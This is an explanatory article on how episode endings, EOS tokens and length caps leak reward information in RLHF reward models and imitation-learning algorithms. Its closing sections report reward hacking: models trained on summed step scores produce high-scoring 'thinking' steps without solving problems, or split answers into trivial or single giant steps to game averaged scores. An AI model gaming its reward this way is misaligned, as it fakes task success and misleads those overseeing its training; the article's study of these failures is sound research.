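# Termination and truncation signals in reward models learned from human comparisons

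## How a reward model is trained on finished responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. People compare answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. During this training it is called the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT in 2022. Developers have since combined it with other kinds of training, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) still describes it as the main part of the stage that fits a model to human preferences.

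A reward model of this kind scores a response only after generation has stopped. Generation can stop because the language model ended the response or because the response was cut off, and this distinction is easily lost between the rater's judgment and the reward model's score.

### Tokens and where a response stops

A language model writes in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. It produces text by predicting one token at a time from all the tokens before it. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers can split the same text differently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept only human-written summaries of Reddit posts that were 24 to 48 tokens long. When Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt that experiment with a different tokenizer in *The N+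 Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the longest of the same summaries was 53 tokens. In one of their examples, "Been" splits into "Be" and "en", while "with" is a single token.

Next-token prediction does not by itself determine where a response should end. Developers therefore put a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token at the end of each example answer, so that the model learns to predict it where an answer is complete. The response ends when the model emits this token. The EOS token is an entry in the model's vocabulary like any other, but raters do not see it.

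A model has to learn to stop, and it can fail to. Programmers often reuse the EOS token as padding, the filler that brings the texts in a batch to equal length. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the real EOS tokens too. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often doesn't stop writing.

If a language model doesn't produce an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, a length cap usually stops it. The cap is the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response. Every language model has an outer limit, its context window, which is the amount of text it can handle at once, but engineers often set a much lower cap because long responses take more time and memory. A response that reaches the cap ends wherever it happens to be, perhaps in the middle of a sentence, and has no EOS token.

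### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to answer by imitating examples. The three steps that follow are collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, and training the policy.

Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries of each Reddit post from several sources, including the current policy, the model it started from and the post's author. Raters picked the better summary in each pair, and the published dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model is trained on noisy labels.

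The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced. The old layer turned the network's internal state into a prediction of the next token; the new one turns it into one number, which most implementations read at the EOS token. To fit that number to the raters' choices, engineers use a model of paired comparisons that goes by the name of Bradley-Terry. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability

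p_i / (p_i + p_j).

If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, this probability becomes sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for one comparison, on a prompt x, is then

L = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives one response a score of 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first response. The loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred the first response and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with confidence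 hardly change it.

Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73% probability that the first response is preferred, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that example answers written by people averaged zero.

This loss depends on the prompt, the two responses as the network receives them, and which one won, but not on the raters' reasons. The network can therefore lower the loss by using any input feature that helps predict the winner, even one that no rater noticed. This is often harmless because most of what predicts a rater's choice is what the rater was looking at, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee that.

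In the last step the policy writes responses to a fresh supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in these papers PPO, short for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity that the policy maximises has a second part:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)].

Here y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability the policy assigns to it, π_start(y|x) is the probability the model assigned to it before this step began, and β is a constant. The second part penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues include it partly to keep the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty slows the drift, but if some irrelevant feature raises the score, the policy still gains by producing more of it.

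### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and people who train simulated robots have long dealt with two ways an episode, or one run of a task, can end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for such tasks, distinguishes them by cause. An episode terminates when it reaches a state that ends the task, typically success or failure. It is truncated when time runs out, although it could have continued.

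In Hopper, a simulation in which a one-legged robot has to move forward, an episode can end by termination or truncation. It terminates if the robot falls over, and the simulator truncates it if the robot is still hopping at step 1,000, which *Learning to Locomote* (2020) gives as the default time limit for such simulations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm that confuses the two can learn worse behaviour, because it treats a truncated episode as if no further reward were possible. The distinction is now routine. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast functions for reinforcement learning, describes a truncated episode as one that "continues in principle".

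A language model policy usually ends the task by emitting an EOS token, which counts as termination, whereas running into a length cap counts as truncation. Huang and colleagues print several models' summaries of one man's Reddit post. The summary from their RLHF-trained model ends with "What do I do? Completely lost" and an EOS token. The base model, which has had no training in summarising, repeatedly states what sort of relationship the man is in and breaks off after "You're in a" without an EOS token, so its output was almost certainly truncated.

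A large reward model gave the finished summary 2.87 and the broken one −6.72. The broken one, written by the base model, is repetitive and barely a summary, so it would deserve a low score even with a full stop and an EOS token, and it would be a mistake to attribute the gap to the endings. A model that rambles is also more likely to reach the length cap, so bad content and a cut-off ending tend to occur in the same response, and it is hard to tell from the score alone which of them lowered it.

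### What counts as leakage

Leakage, in the sense that matters here, is information about the preference label that reaches the reward model through how a sample was stopped and not through what the rater judged. (Pardo and colleagues use the same word for something else, an error in which an algorithm credits a state with rewards that are out of its reach.)

Many cases that look like leakage reflect a rater's real preference. For example, a rater comparing two bread recipes may reject one because it stops mid-sentence. Her choice is reasonable because half a recipe is a worse answer, and the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave for their final evaluations told raters to think about which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A reward model that learns from her to mark down unfinished recipes has learned a real preference, because she saw the defect and judged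 it, even though the length cap caused it.

The same holds when the task requires brevity. Stiennon and colleagues aimed to produce good summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so a summary that cannot convey its point within that limit fails the task as they defined it.

Suppose the comparisons come from two models. The older one is wordy and often hits the length cap, while the newer one is brief and nearly always ends with an EOS token. Raters prefer the newer model because it makes fewer mistakes. Responses without an EOS token therefore lose more often, and the reward model can lower its loss by marking them down. This penalty is an artefact of which models supplied the samples and where the cap was set, not a preference that any rater expressed. When the policy later writes a long, accurate answer that hits the cap, the answer loses points for lacking an EOS token.

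The clearest example is a response that a length cap happens to cut off right after a full stop. The text reads as complete, so a rater would treat it exactly like a response that had ended on its own, but the reward model may receive an EOS token for one and not the other. Because the raters never saw that token, it cannot have caused any of their choices. It can only have correlated with something that did, such as the older model's mistakes, so a reward model that relies on the token is using it as a substitute for what the raters cared about.

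Most real cases are less clear-cut than this. When a response stops in mid-sentence, the truncation is visible to both the rater and the reward model. Truncated responses are also as long as the cap allows, and the instructions from Ouyang and colleagues count "overly long or rambling answers" against a response, so raters have a legitimate reason to dislike many of them. It can also be unclear what the rater saw. A screenshot of the rating interface in the same paper shows several summaries of an article about parrots, one of which stops at the words "in ways that are strikingly". The paper doesn't explain why. The model may have hit a cap, or the box on the screen may have been too small for the text. If the box was too small, the raters would have ranked an incomplete sentence while the reward model trained on the complete one.

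### Where an ending can enter

How a response ends can affect the reward model at three points, one of which is the comparison data. Some datasets mix responses from different sources. The dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, for example, included both human-written and model-written summaries. The sources may differ both in quality and in how often a length cap cut responses off. If they do, the raters' choices will correlate to some degree with how the responses end.

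The reward model's input and the position where its score is read also matter. The program that prepares the input tokens may add an EOS token to every response, including those that never had one, or shorten responses that exceed its own length cap. The sample code in Lambert's *Reward Modeling* takes the score from the last token that is not padding, which is the EOS token if there is one and otherwise the last token of the response.

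Truncation can enter at one last point, during policy training, when new responses hit a length cap that may differ from the one in force when raters compared responses. Engineers sometimes handle this with a rule. Huang and colleagues use a missing-EOS penalty, which replaces the score of any response without an EOS token with a fixed −1. This rule penalizes truncation explicitly, without using the reward model, so a policy that learns to finish its responses under it is not evidence that the reward model had learned anything about endings.

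Raters judge the text they can read. The reward model trains on their preference labels, but its input may also indicate whether each response ended with an EOS token or hit a length cap. Does this difference, which the raters did not judge, help the model predict the labels? If so, how much of the score depends on it?

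## How episode endings reveal the reward in control tasks

Episode endings caused problems for reward learning before anyone applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the task's own reward. Raters compared clips of one to two seconds, and the reward model learned to predict a reward for every time step instead of one score for the whole clip. The agent trained to maximize the sum of these rewards. It was supposed to learn its goal only from the comparisons.

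Many standard tasks end an episode when the agent dies or falls over. Christiano and colleagues found that such rules "encode information about the task even when the reward function is not observable", and they eliminated variable-length episodes from the tasks. In the robotics tasks, they let the simulation continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like the rest of the reward. In Atari, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game was over. The game still restarted, but the learning algorithm treated the whole run as one continuous episode. In experiments where a program, rather than a human, compared clips by the true score, they also replaced each game's ending, except in Pong, with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

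The ablation experiments removed parts of the method one at a time, but none restored the old episode endings, so any estimate of the effect's size has to come from later work.

### Why the sign of the reward can be enough

The developers of imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations or comparisons, argue this with two classic tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the episode ends when it arrives. The developers write that an algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

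Suppose that a CartPole episode lasts at most 500 steps and that the learned reward is +0.1 at every step, whatever the agent does. An agent that drops the pole after 20 steps collects 2, and one that keeps it up to the end collects 50. Reinforcement learning pushes the total up, so the agent learns to balance the pole, although the reward contains nothing about poles. If the constant is −0.1, the totals are −2 and −50, and the agent learns to drop the pole as fast as it can. (All this depends on the agent earning a reward at every step, whereas a language model's response gets a single score.)

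In MountainCar, a constant reward helps the agent only if it is negative. At −0.1 per step, a car that reaches the top in 120 steps loses 12, while one that stays in the valley for 500 steps loses 50. Once the agent has reached the top a few times by chance, this difference gives it a reason to go there quickly, whereas a reward of +0.1 per step would give it a reason to stay in the valley.

The information comes from whoever programmed the simulator and decided that a fallen pole ends the episode but a tilted one doesn't. Such rules are useful because they save the agent from practising in states where its actions no longer matter. But programmers have to design them by hand for each task, knowing what the task is. An algorithm that only gets the sign of the reward right will then look as if it had learned the task from human data. As imitation's developers point out, success on these tasks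 predicts very little about real-world tasks, which don't usually have such informative stopping rules.

### Survival bias and termination bias

An algorithm may not even have to learn the sign, because the formula for the reward can fix it in advance. The best-studied case is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works from an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. GAIL trains a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. For each state s and action a, the discriminator outputs a probability D that the pair came from the expert, and the agent earns more for pairs that pass as the expert's. Programmers commonly compute this reward in one of two ways:

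r = −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or

r = log D, which is never positive.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced the problem to what the algorithm assumes happens after an episode ends. Reinforcement learning commonly treats the agent as entering an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where the reward is always zero. This works with the task's true reward, because the designer chose the other rewards with that zero in mind, but a learned reward isn't set relative to that zero. The zero therefore discourages the agent from ending the episode if the learned reward is positive at every step, and encourages it to do so if the reward is negative at every step. GAIL and several related methods nevertheless assign the zero implicitly.

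*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the pull towards long episodes "survival bias" and the pull towards short ones "termination bias".

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate survival bias in a task with three states. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can either move to the goal, which ends the episode, or step back to state 1. The expert reaches the goal in two moves, while the agent in this example steps back once before following the expert's route. The best possible discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, because that move makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's. It gives D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, which makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms,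 the rewards for these two moves are 0.30 and 0.477, and the reward for the step back, which the expert never makes, is about 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each reward counts for 1% less than it would have one step earlier, the two routes are worth

expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

detour: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The agent therefore gets more reward by taking the detour, and would get still more by repeating it. A better discriminator would not help, since this one is already optimal.

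The formula log D has the opposite fault. It penalizes the agent at every step, so in tasks that require staying upright, the agent learns to end the episode.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, uses the sum of the two formulas' rewards, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues still expect a bias early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's and most rewards are negative. Jena and colleagues recommend the same formula as unbiased, and it did at least as well as every alternative in their five tasks. But all five require the agent to reach or open something, and none rewards staying alive. Early negative rewards would do the most harm in tasks that reward staying alive.

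### How far an ending alone can take an agent

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the bias without any learned reward by fixing an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action. Under the positive formula, this gives the agent the same positive reward at each step. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000 on Hopper, the one-legged robot. This was about a third of the expert's score, but higher than that of behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's actions directly.

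imitation's developers cite this result as GAIL reaching a third of expert performance without seeing a demonstration. The figure is right, though hardly anything of GAIL remained in the experiment beyond its reward formula. A third of the score may also be much less than a third of the skill. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for staying up, and Pardo and colleagues saw one of their own Hopper agents learn to stay in place and collect it.

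Jena and colleagues ran the corresponding test for termination bias in small grid worlds, with a constant negative reward and 60 test episodes per task. In one world, the only way to end an episode is to walk to the goal, and the agent succeeded every time. With a constant positive reward, it never did. In another world, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. The agent with the negative reward succeeded in 38% of episodes, not far above the 25% expected if it simply opened the nearest door. It never succeeded in a third world, where it has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one has been opened.

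In the blog post *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) found a similar pattern with agents that learn from images. She removed the expert's data from GAIL's training, which left a reward that was negative everywhere and made no useful distinctions. The agent learned several mazes on which the intact algorithm failed, presumably because matching the expert interfered with the simpler task of learning to exit quickly. It did not learn to cross a room with lava, where stepping into the lava also ends the episode. However, none of the strictly constant rewards she tried worked, which she suggests could be due to the difficulty of learning from images, too little tuning or the discount factor.

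How much an episode's ending reveals about the reward depends on the stopping rule. The ending can reveal the whole task when the easiest way to end the episode, or to avoid ending it, is also what the designer wanted. It reveals much less when an episode can end in either success or failure.

### Why correcting the bias leaves the information in place

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by dropping the assumed zero. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds one number to the description of each state, which is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise. In the terminated state all the other numbers are zero. The discriminator sees terminated states in the expert's data and in the agent's, so it can learn a reward r(end) for them as it does for any other state. If the episode terminates after step T, the return from that step is

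R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(end) + γ² r(end) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(end) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the fraction comes to 99 times r(end).

With the same constant reward of +0.1 but no time limit, a robot that stays up forever collects a discounted total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If terminated states give zero reward, a robot that falls on its first step collects only 0.1. If they give 0.1 like every other state, it collects 0.1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10. This equals the total for staying up, so the constant reward, which contains no information about the task, no longer favours either outcome.

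The correction also helped in two tasks with a simulated robot arm. One task was to reach a block in as few frames as possible, and the other was to push one block up against another. GAIL with the positive formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while DAC, which includes the correction, learned quickly.

Episode endings remain informative even after the correction. An expert Hopper hardly ever falls, so terminated states appear mostly in the agent's data, and the discriminator learns to give them a low reward. An expert in a maze ends every episode by reaching the exit, so the discriminator learns to give that ending a high reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) also note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learned reward for the absorbing state is usually low in tasks about staying alive and high in tasks about reaching a goal quickly.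 The algorithm now has to learn this reward from data, but it is still a single number, and it is useful only because a programmer chose to stop episodes at those points.

The imitation library's developers think the correction only ensures that all algorithms can exploit the leak equally, and the Hopper and maze examples support their view. Dsouza, by contrast, describes the correction as plugging the leak.

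The correction also has the same weaknesses as the stopping rule. DAC uses a single terminated state for all endings, and the reward for that state, multiplied by about 99, can outweigh whatever the agent earned for ending the episode in the right way. In the world with four doors, Jena and colleagues' version of DAC opened the red door 26% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

### What happens when the reward comes from comparisons

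*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two small tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to test for these biases in isolation. Both have three states. Every action in state 0 leads to state 1, where the agent can either go back or move to state 2, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after 10 steps. In EarlyTerm+ the reward is 1 per step, so the agent should keep moving between states 0 and 1 for a total of about 10. In EarlyTerm− the reward is −1 per step, so the agent should go straight to state 2 for a total of about −2. An algorithm that always favours long episodes, or always favours short ones, will get one task right and the other wrong.

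Freire and colleagues tested several algorithms, including AIRL, behavioural cloning, the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues, and three implementations of GAIL. They ran each with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps per run. The demonstration-based algorithms learned from an optimal expert's demonstrations, and the comparison-based method learned from comparisons computed from the true reward.

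Two of the GAIL implementations, one of them from the imitation library, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three nominally implement the same algorithm, so a researcher who compared them on Hopper or in a maze could easily have mistaken the effect of the reward's sign for better learning.

The comparison-based method's performance on both tasks ranged from expert to random, depending on the seed. The implementation compares clips of equal length, and every step within a task has the same reward, so all clips have the same total reward and the comparisons give no information about the reward's sign. The reward network therefore keeps the values set by its random starting weights, and the agent behaves like an expert if those values happen to have the right sign.

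As with scores for whole responses, comparisons of clips depend only on differences, in this case between the clips' summed rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises the sum for each k-step clip by kc, so the difference between two such clips stays the same. Even unlimited comparisons of equal-length clips therefore cannot identify c, yet its value can determine whether the agent tries to prolong an episode or end it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if preferences depend only on summed rewards, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour when episodes can differ in length.

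Christiano and colleagues set the reward's additive constant by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero. When episodes have a fixed length, the shift is harmless because it changes every episode's total by the same amount. When episodes vary in length, the shift could have given the agent a reason to end any episode that was going worse than average.

Another way to learn the constant is to include transitions after the end of an episode, with their reward fixed at zero, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Suppose one clip has ten ordinary steps and another has three, followed by seven of these zero-reward steps. Adding c to every ordinary step raises the first total by 10c and the second by 3c, so the comparison carries information about c. They also suggest that the undetermined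 constant may be one reason fixed horizons are common in this field.

### Time limits need a different rule

Confusing truncation with termination is a separate mistake, which can occur even with the task's true reward.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of the future reward to expect from state s. After each step they move this estimate towards a target, which they build partly from their own estimate for the next state, s′. The term for this is bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues give the following rule for the target in tasks that have no natural time limit:

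y = r, if the task itself ended the episode

y = r + γ v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit.

Suppose a hopping robot receives a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so hopping forever has a discounted return of 100. If the robot falls, it receives no further reward, and the value target for its last step is 1. If the time limit ends the episode mid-hop, the robot could have continued, so the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1 for a good hop. Similar postures earlier in the episode had targets close to 100, so the value estimate drifts towards an average of the two targets, which is too low.

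With the correct rule, which bootstraps at the time limit, a Hopper agent trained only on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. Pardo and colleagues also tried a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where training episodes lasted at most three steps. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the goal worth 50 from anywhere on the grid, while the agent that didn't always went to the nearer goal.

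Some time limits are part of the task. If a robot has to travel as far as it can in 300 steps, nothing after step 300 counts, so the limit is a termination. The agent then needs the remaining time as an input. When Pardo and colleagues gave their Hopper agent this input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end.

To apply the rule, an algorithm needs to know why each episode stopped. Dsouza notes that a widely used software interface for these tasks provides one flag for the end of an episode and another for a time-out. In a maze, the two flags together reveal whether the agent reached the exit. So the information an algorithm needs to handle time limits correctly also reveals something about the reward, unless episodes can end only by time-out.

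### Fixed horizons

imitation's developers therefore recommend that researchers test reward-learning algorithms only in tasks with a fixed horizon, where every episode lasts the same number of steps. *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduces the library, includes the same advice on the grounds that variable horizons have confounded earlier evaluations. Gleave and Toyer also prefer a fixed horizon to a learned absorbing-state reward for comparing existing algorithms, because it avoids the problem altogether.

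The library enforces the advice by stopping with an error, by default, if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the comparison-based method on a task with a variable horizon. It doesn't check for this with behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so can't exploit episode length.

Some tasks, such as the running robot HalfCheetah, already have a fixed horizon. The companion project seals, which also hosts the EarlyTerm tasks, supplies fixed-horizon versions of many others. In its version of CartPole, the episode continues after the pole falls, and the flag for the end of an episode never changes. A constant reward of +0.1 therefore earns 50 over 500 steps whether or not the pole falls, so the algorithm has to learn from its data that a fallen pole is bad.

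Continuing an episode after its outcome is settled wastes training time that early endings were meant to save. Dsouza adds that it is unclear what an agent should do if the episode continues after it reaches its goal.

Users of the imitation library can switch the check off, and its developers list three situations in which that may be appropriate: studying the bias itself, testing that the software still runs on such tasks, and working on a task whose stopping rule is trivial compared with its goal. In their example of the third, a robot must solve a Rubik's cube, and its episodes end when it falls over. The endings may teach the robot to stay upright, but almost all of the problem remains. Even then, the developers want researchers to disclose the side channel prominently.

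## Why one score per response changes the problem

Language model responses vary in length at least as much as a robot's episodes do, and engineers can't make them all the same length, since naming a capital city takes less text than writing an essay. Standard RLHF mostly avoids the problem with variable length because the reward model gives each response one score, so the policy doesn't collect a learned reward at every token.

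### Adding a constant to every score

In the control tasks, the agent's total for an episode of T steps is a sum of learned rewards:

G = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_T, a_T).

In standard RLHF, the learned part of the total for a response y to a prompt x is a single term:

G = r(x, y).

Adding a constant c to every output of the reward network raises the summed reward of a T-step episode by cT, but raises a response's single score by c. With c = 0.1, a 500-step episode gains 50, while a response gains 0.1 whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000, so comparisons between responses don't change.

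Comparisons of whole responses therefore leave c undetermined, as comparisons of equal-length clips do, but here its value does not affect the policy. Knox and colleagues describe language model fine-tuning as the case where each compared segment has length 1, with the whole response as a single action. Every episode then lasts exactly one step, so the horizon is fixed.

If every response scores 0.1, training does not change the policy on average. RLHF therefore has no counterpart to the untrained discriminator whose rewards trained a Hopper policy to a third of the expert's score.

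All this assumes that later rewards count in full. PPO still works token by token, so engineers have to choose a discount factor. Huang and colleagues set it to 1, which the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as common for language models. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of 2 would be worth about 0.73 from the start of a 100-token response and 0.10 from the start of a 300-token one, and a score of −2 would be worth −0.73 and −0.10. The policy would gain by writing shorter responses if its scores were positive and by writing longer ones if they were negative, so adding a constant to every score could switch it from one to the other. Knox and colleagues show that preferences over segments of length 1 are the same under any discount factor, so the comparisons can't determine which one to use.

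Adding a constant to the reward model's scores also matters if some responses get a fixed score instead, such as the −1 penalty for a missing EOS token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a finished one-sentence summary from the model trained only by imitation scores −3.42, so a response that never stopped would have scored higher, at −1. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they shift the scores so that human-written examples average zero, but this doesn't ensure that every finished response scores above −1.

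### Who ends the episode, and who sees the ending

In Hopper, the simulator ends the episode under a rule written by a programmer who knew the task was to hop. A language model ends its own response by producing an EOS token, and that rule is the same for a recipe as for a mathematical proof, so it contains no information about the task. Neither does the usual length cap, which engineers set to save time and memory. The policy's habit of stopping in sensible places does reflect human knowledge, because the model learned it by imitating finished answers. But the policy has this habit before it receives any reward, and the habit doesn't show which of two finished answers people prefer.

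Raters in the two settings also see different things. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips of 15 to 60 time steps in the robotics tasks and 25 in Atari, and told them to judge only what happened in the clip. If an Atari agent was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat its play as average, but if they saw it die, the clip was "definitely bad". A death just before the clip therefore had no effect on the label. If the learning algorithm had still received the signal that a game was over, that death would have affected the agent's training without any rater judging it.

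In RLHF, raters read whole responses, including the point where the text stops. Unless engineers add a separate penalty, an ending can affect the policy's reward only through the score from a network fitted to the raters' choices. If endings and choices were unrelated in the training comparisons, training would not systematically teach the reward model to score one kind of ending above another. Leakage in text therefore requires the reward model to learn it from a correlation in the data, whereas in control a constant reward and a stopping rule are enough to cause it.

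### What is left to earn after a cut

When a time limit stops a hopping robot, bootstrapping adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned by continuing. A response that hits a length cap has earned no learned reward before the cut. If the reward model scores the cut-off text, the policy receives the response's only score at that point, and adding an estimate of the finished version's score would reward the same response twice. Engineers could instead withhold the score and bootstrap from PPO's value network, which predicts the remaining reward at each token.

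In the usual formal definition, an episode ends when the model emits an EOS token or reaches the maximum length, and the reward model scores the response in either case. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li et al., 2025) uses this definition.

Some stopping rules for text do depend on the task. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems, with a reward for solving the problem and no learned reward model. The method stops a response when the sampled tokens have strayed too far from the model's top choices, relative to the remaining reward that the value network predicts. The stopped response receives a fixed penalty and no bootstrapped value. On problems from the AIME 2024 competition, a model trained this way scored 46.3%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO. A variant that stopped responses at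 random, at about the same rate, scored 42.4%. The penalty seems to help only when the stopped responses were failing, and Li and colleagues concede that their rule sometimes stops a response that could have recovered. As in Hopper, the stopping rule supplies information about success.

### Text generation as a decision process

One could object that a language model acts step by step, and that treating a response as one action hides this. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out the token-level version. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the next state. An EOS token leads to a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero. Rafailov and colleagues find it contradictory that RLHF learns its reward as if a response were a single choice and then optimises the policy token by token.

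This correctly describes the policy's problem. PPO changes the probability of an EOS token at each position, and the policy learns when to stop. The state after the EOS token is also assumed to have zero reward, which is the assumption Kostrikov and colleagues identified as the source of the bias in imitation learning.

The zero reward after termination causes a bias only when the agent would have collected nonzero learned rewards by continuing, and in standard RLHF the learned rewards before the final score are also zero. At each position, the policy can stop and take the score of the current response, or continue and take the score of a longer one. Adding 0.1 to every score improves both options equally. So although the policy makes a long series of decisions, the sign of a constant reward, which is enough to solve CartPole, gives it no reason to stop or continue.

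The token-level theory also shows which ways of spreading a reward over tokens are safe. Rafailov and colleagues use an older result, by which two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a potential Φ, a number attached to each state:

r′(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t).

Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and the total reward changes by Φ(end) − Φ(start). All responses to a prompt have the same start. If Φ is also the same at every ending, for instance zero, the change is equal for all responses and doesn't affect their ranking. A bonus of c per token corresponds to Φ(s_t) = ct, which equals cT at the end of a response of T tokens. This value depends on the response's length, so the bonus can change the ranking.

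### Learned rewards that add up again

Reward models compute a value at every token, but the training loss uses only the value at the EOS token, and PPO ignores the others. Huang and colleagues found that the values before the EOS token are almost always negative. In one summary, most of the values they print lie roughly between −4 and −7, while the value at the EOS token is 0.65. If PPO used the sum of these values as the reward, almost every extra token would lower the total by several points, and the policy would learn to stop at once.

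Some researchers want a reward for each part of a response, because a single score at the end makes it hard to tell which part was responsible. The simplest design learns a reward for each token and adds them up. When two responses have N and M tokens, adding a constant c to every token's reward changes the difference between their totals by c(N − M). Whole responses usually differ in length, so the comparisons determine c. If raters tend to choose longer responses, for whatever reason, the fitted c will tend to be positive, and the policy will receive it for every token it writes.

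Qiu and colleagues reward each sentence by how much it changes the score of the text so far. Suppose the network gives 0.2 to the prompt alone, 0.9 after one sentence and 0.6 after two. The two sentences' rewards are 0.7 and −0.3, and their sum, 0.4, is the last score minus the first. Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the rewards. They point out that with equal weights, the method is equivalent to an ordinary reward model. They learn a weight for each sentence, and since the weights can't add up to more than 1, a bonus of 0.1 per sentence would raise the response's total by at most 0.1. Their model was 2.7% more accurate than a response-level one on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses.

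The number of steps matters more in mathematical reasoning, where some developers use a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that summing these scores taught a model to produce "thinking" steps, which scored well, instead of solving the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains more generally that a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones in a sum. *Stop Summation* also reports a failure closer to the constant offset. The training procedure subtracted a baseline at every step, so if two responses had equal rewards, the one with more steps lost more, and the model eventually wrote its whole answer as a single, very long step.

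Averaging step scores keeps the reward from growing with the number of steps, but the policy still controls how its response is divided into steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models trained with averaged step scores split simple operations into many trivial steps, which raised the share marked correct. Under a different version of the reward, they put the entire solution into one step, which scored 1 out of 1.

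### The KL penalty and DPO

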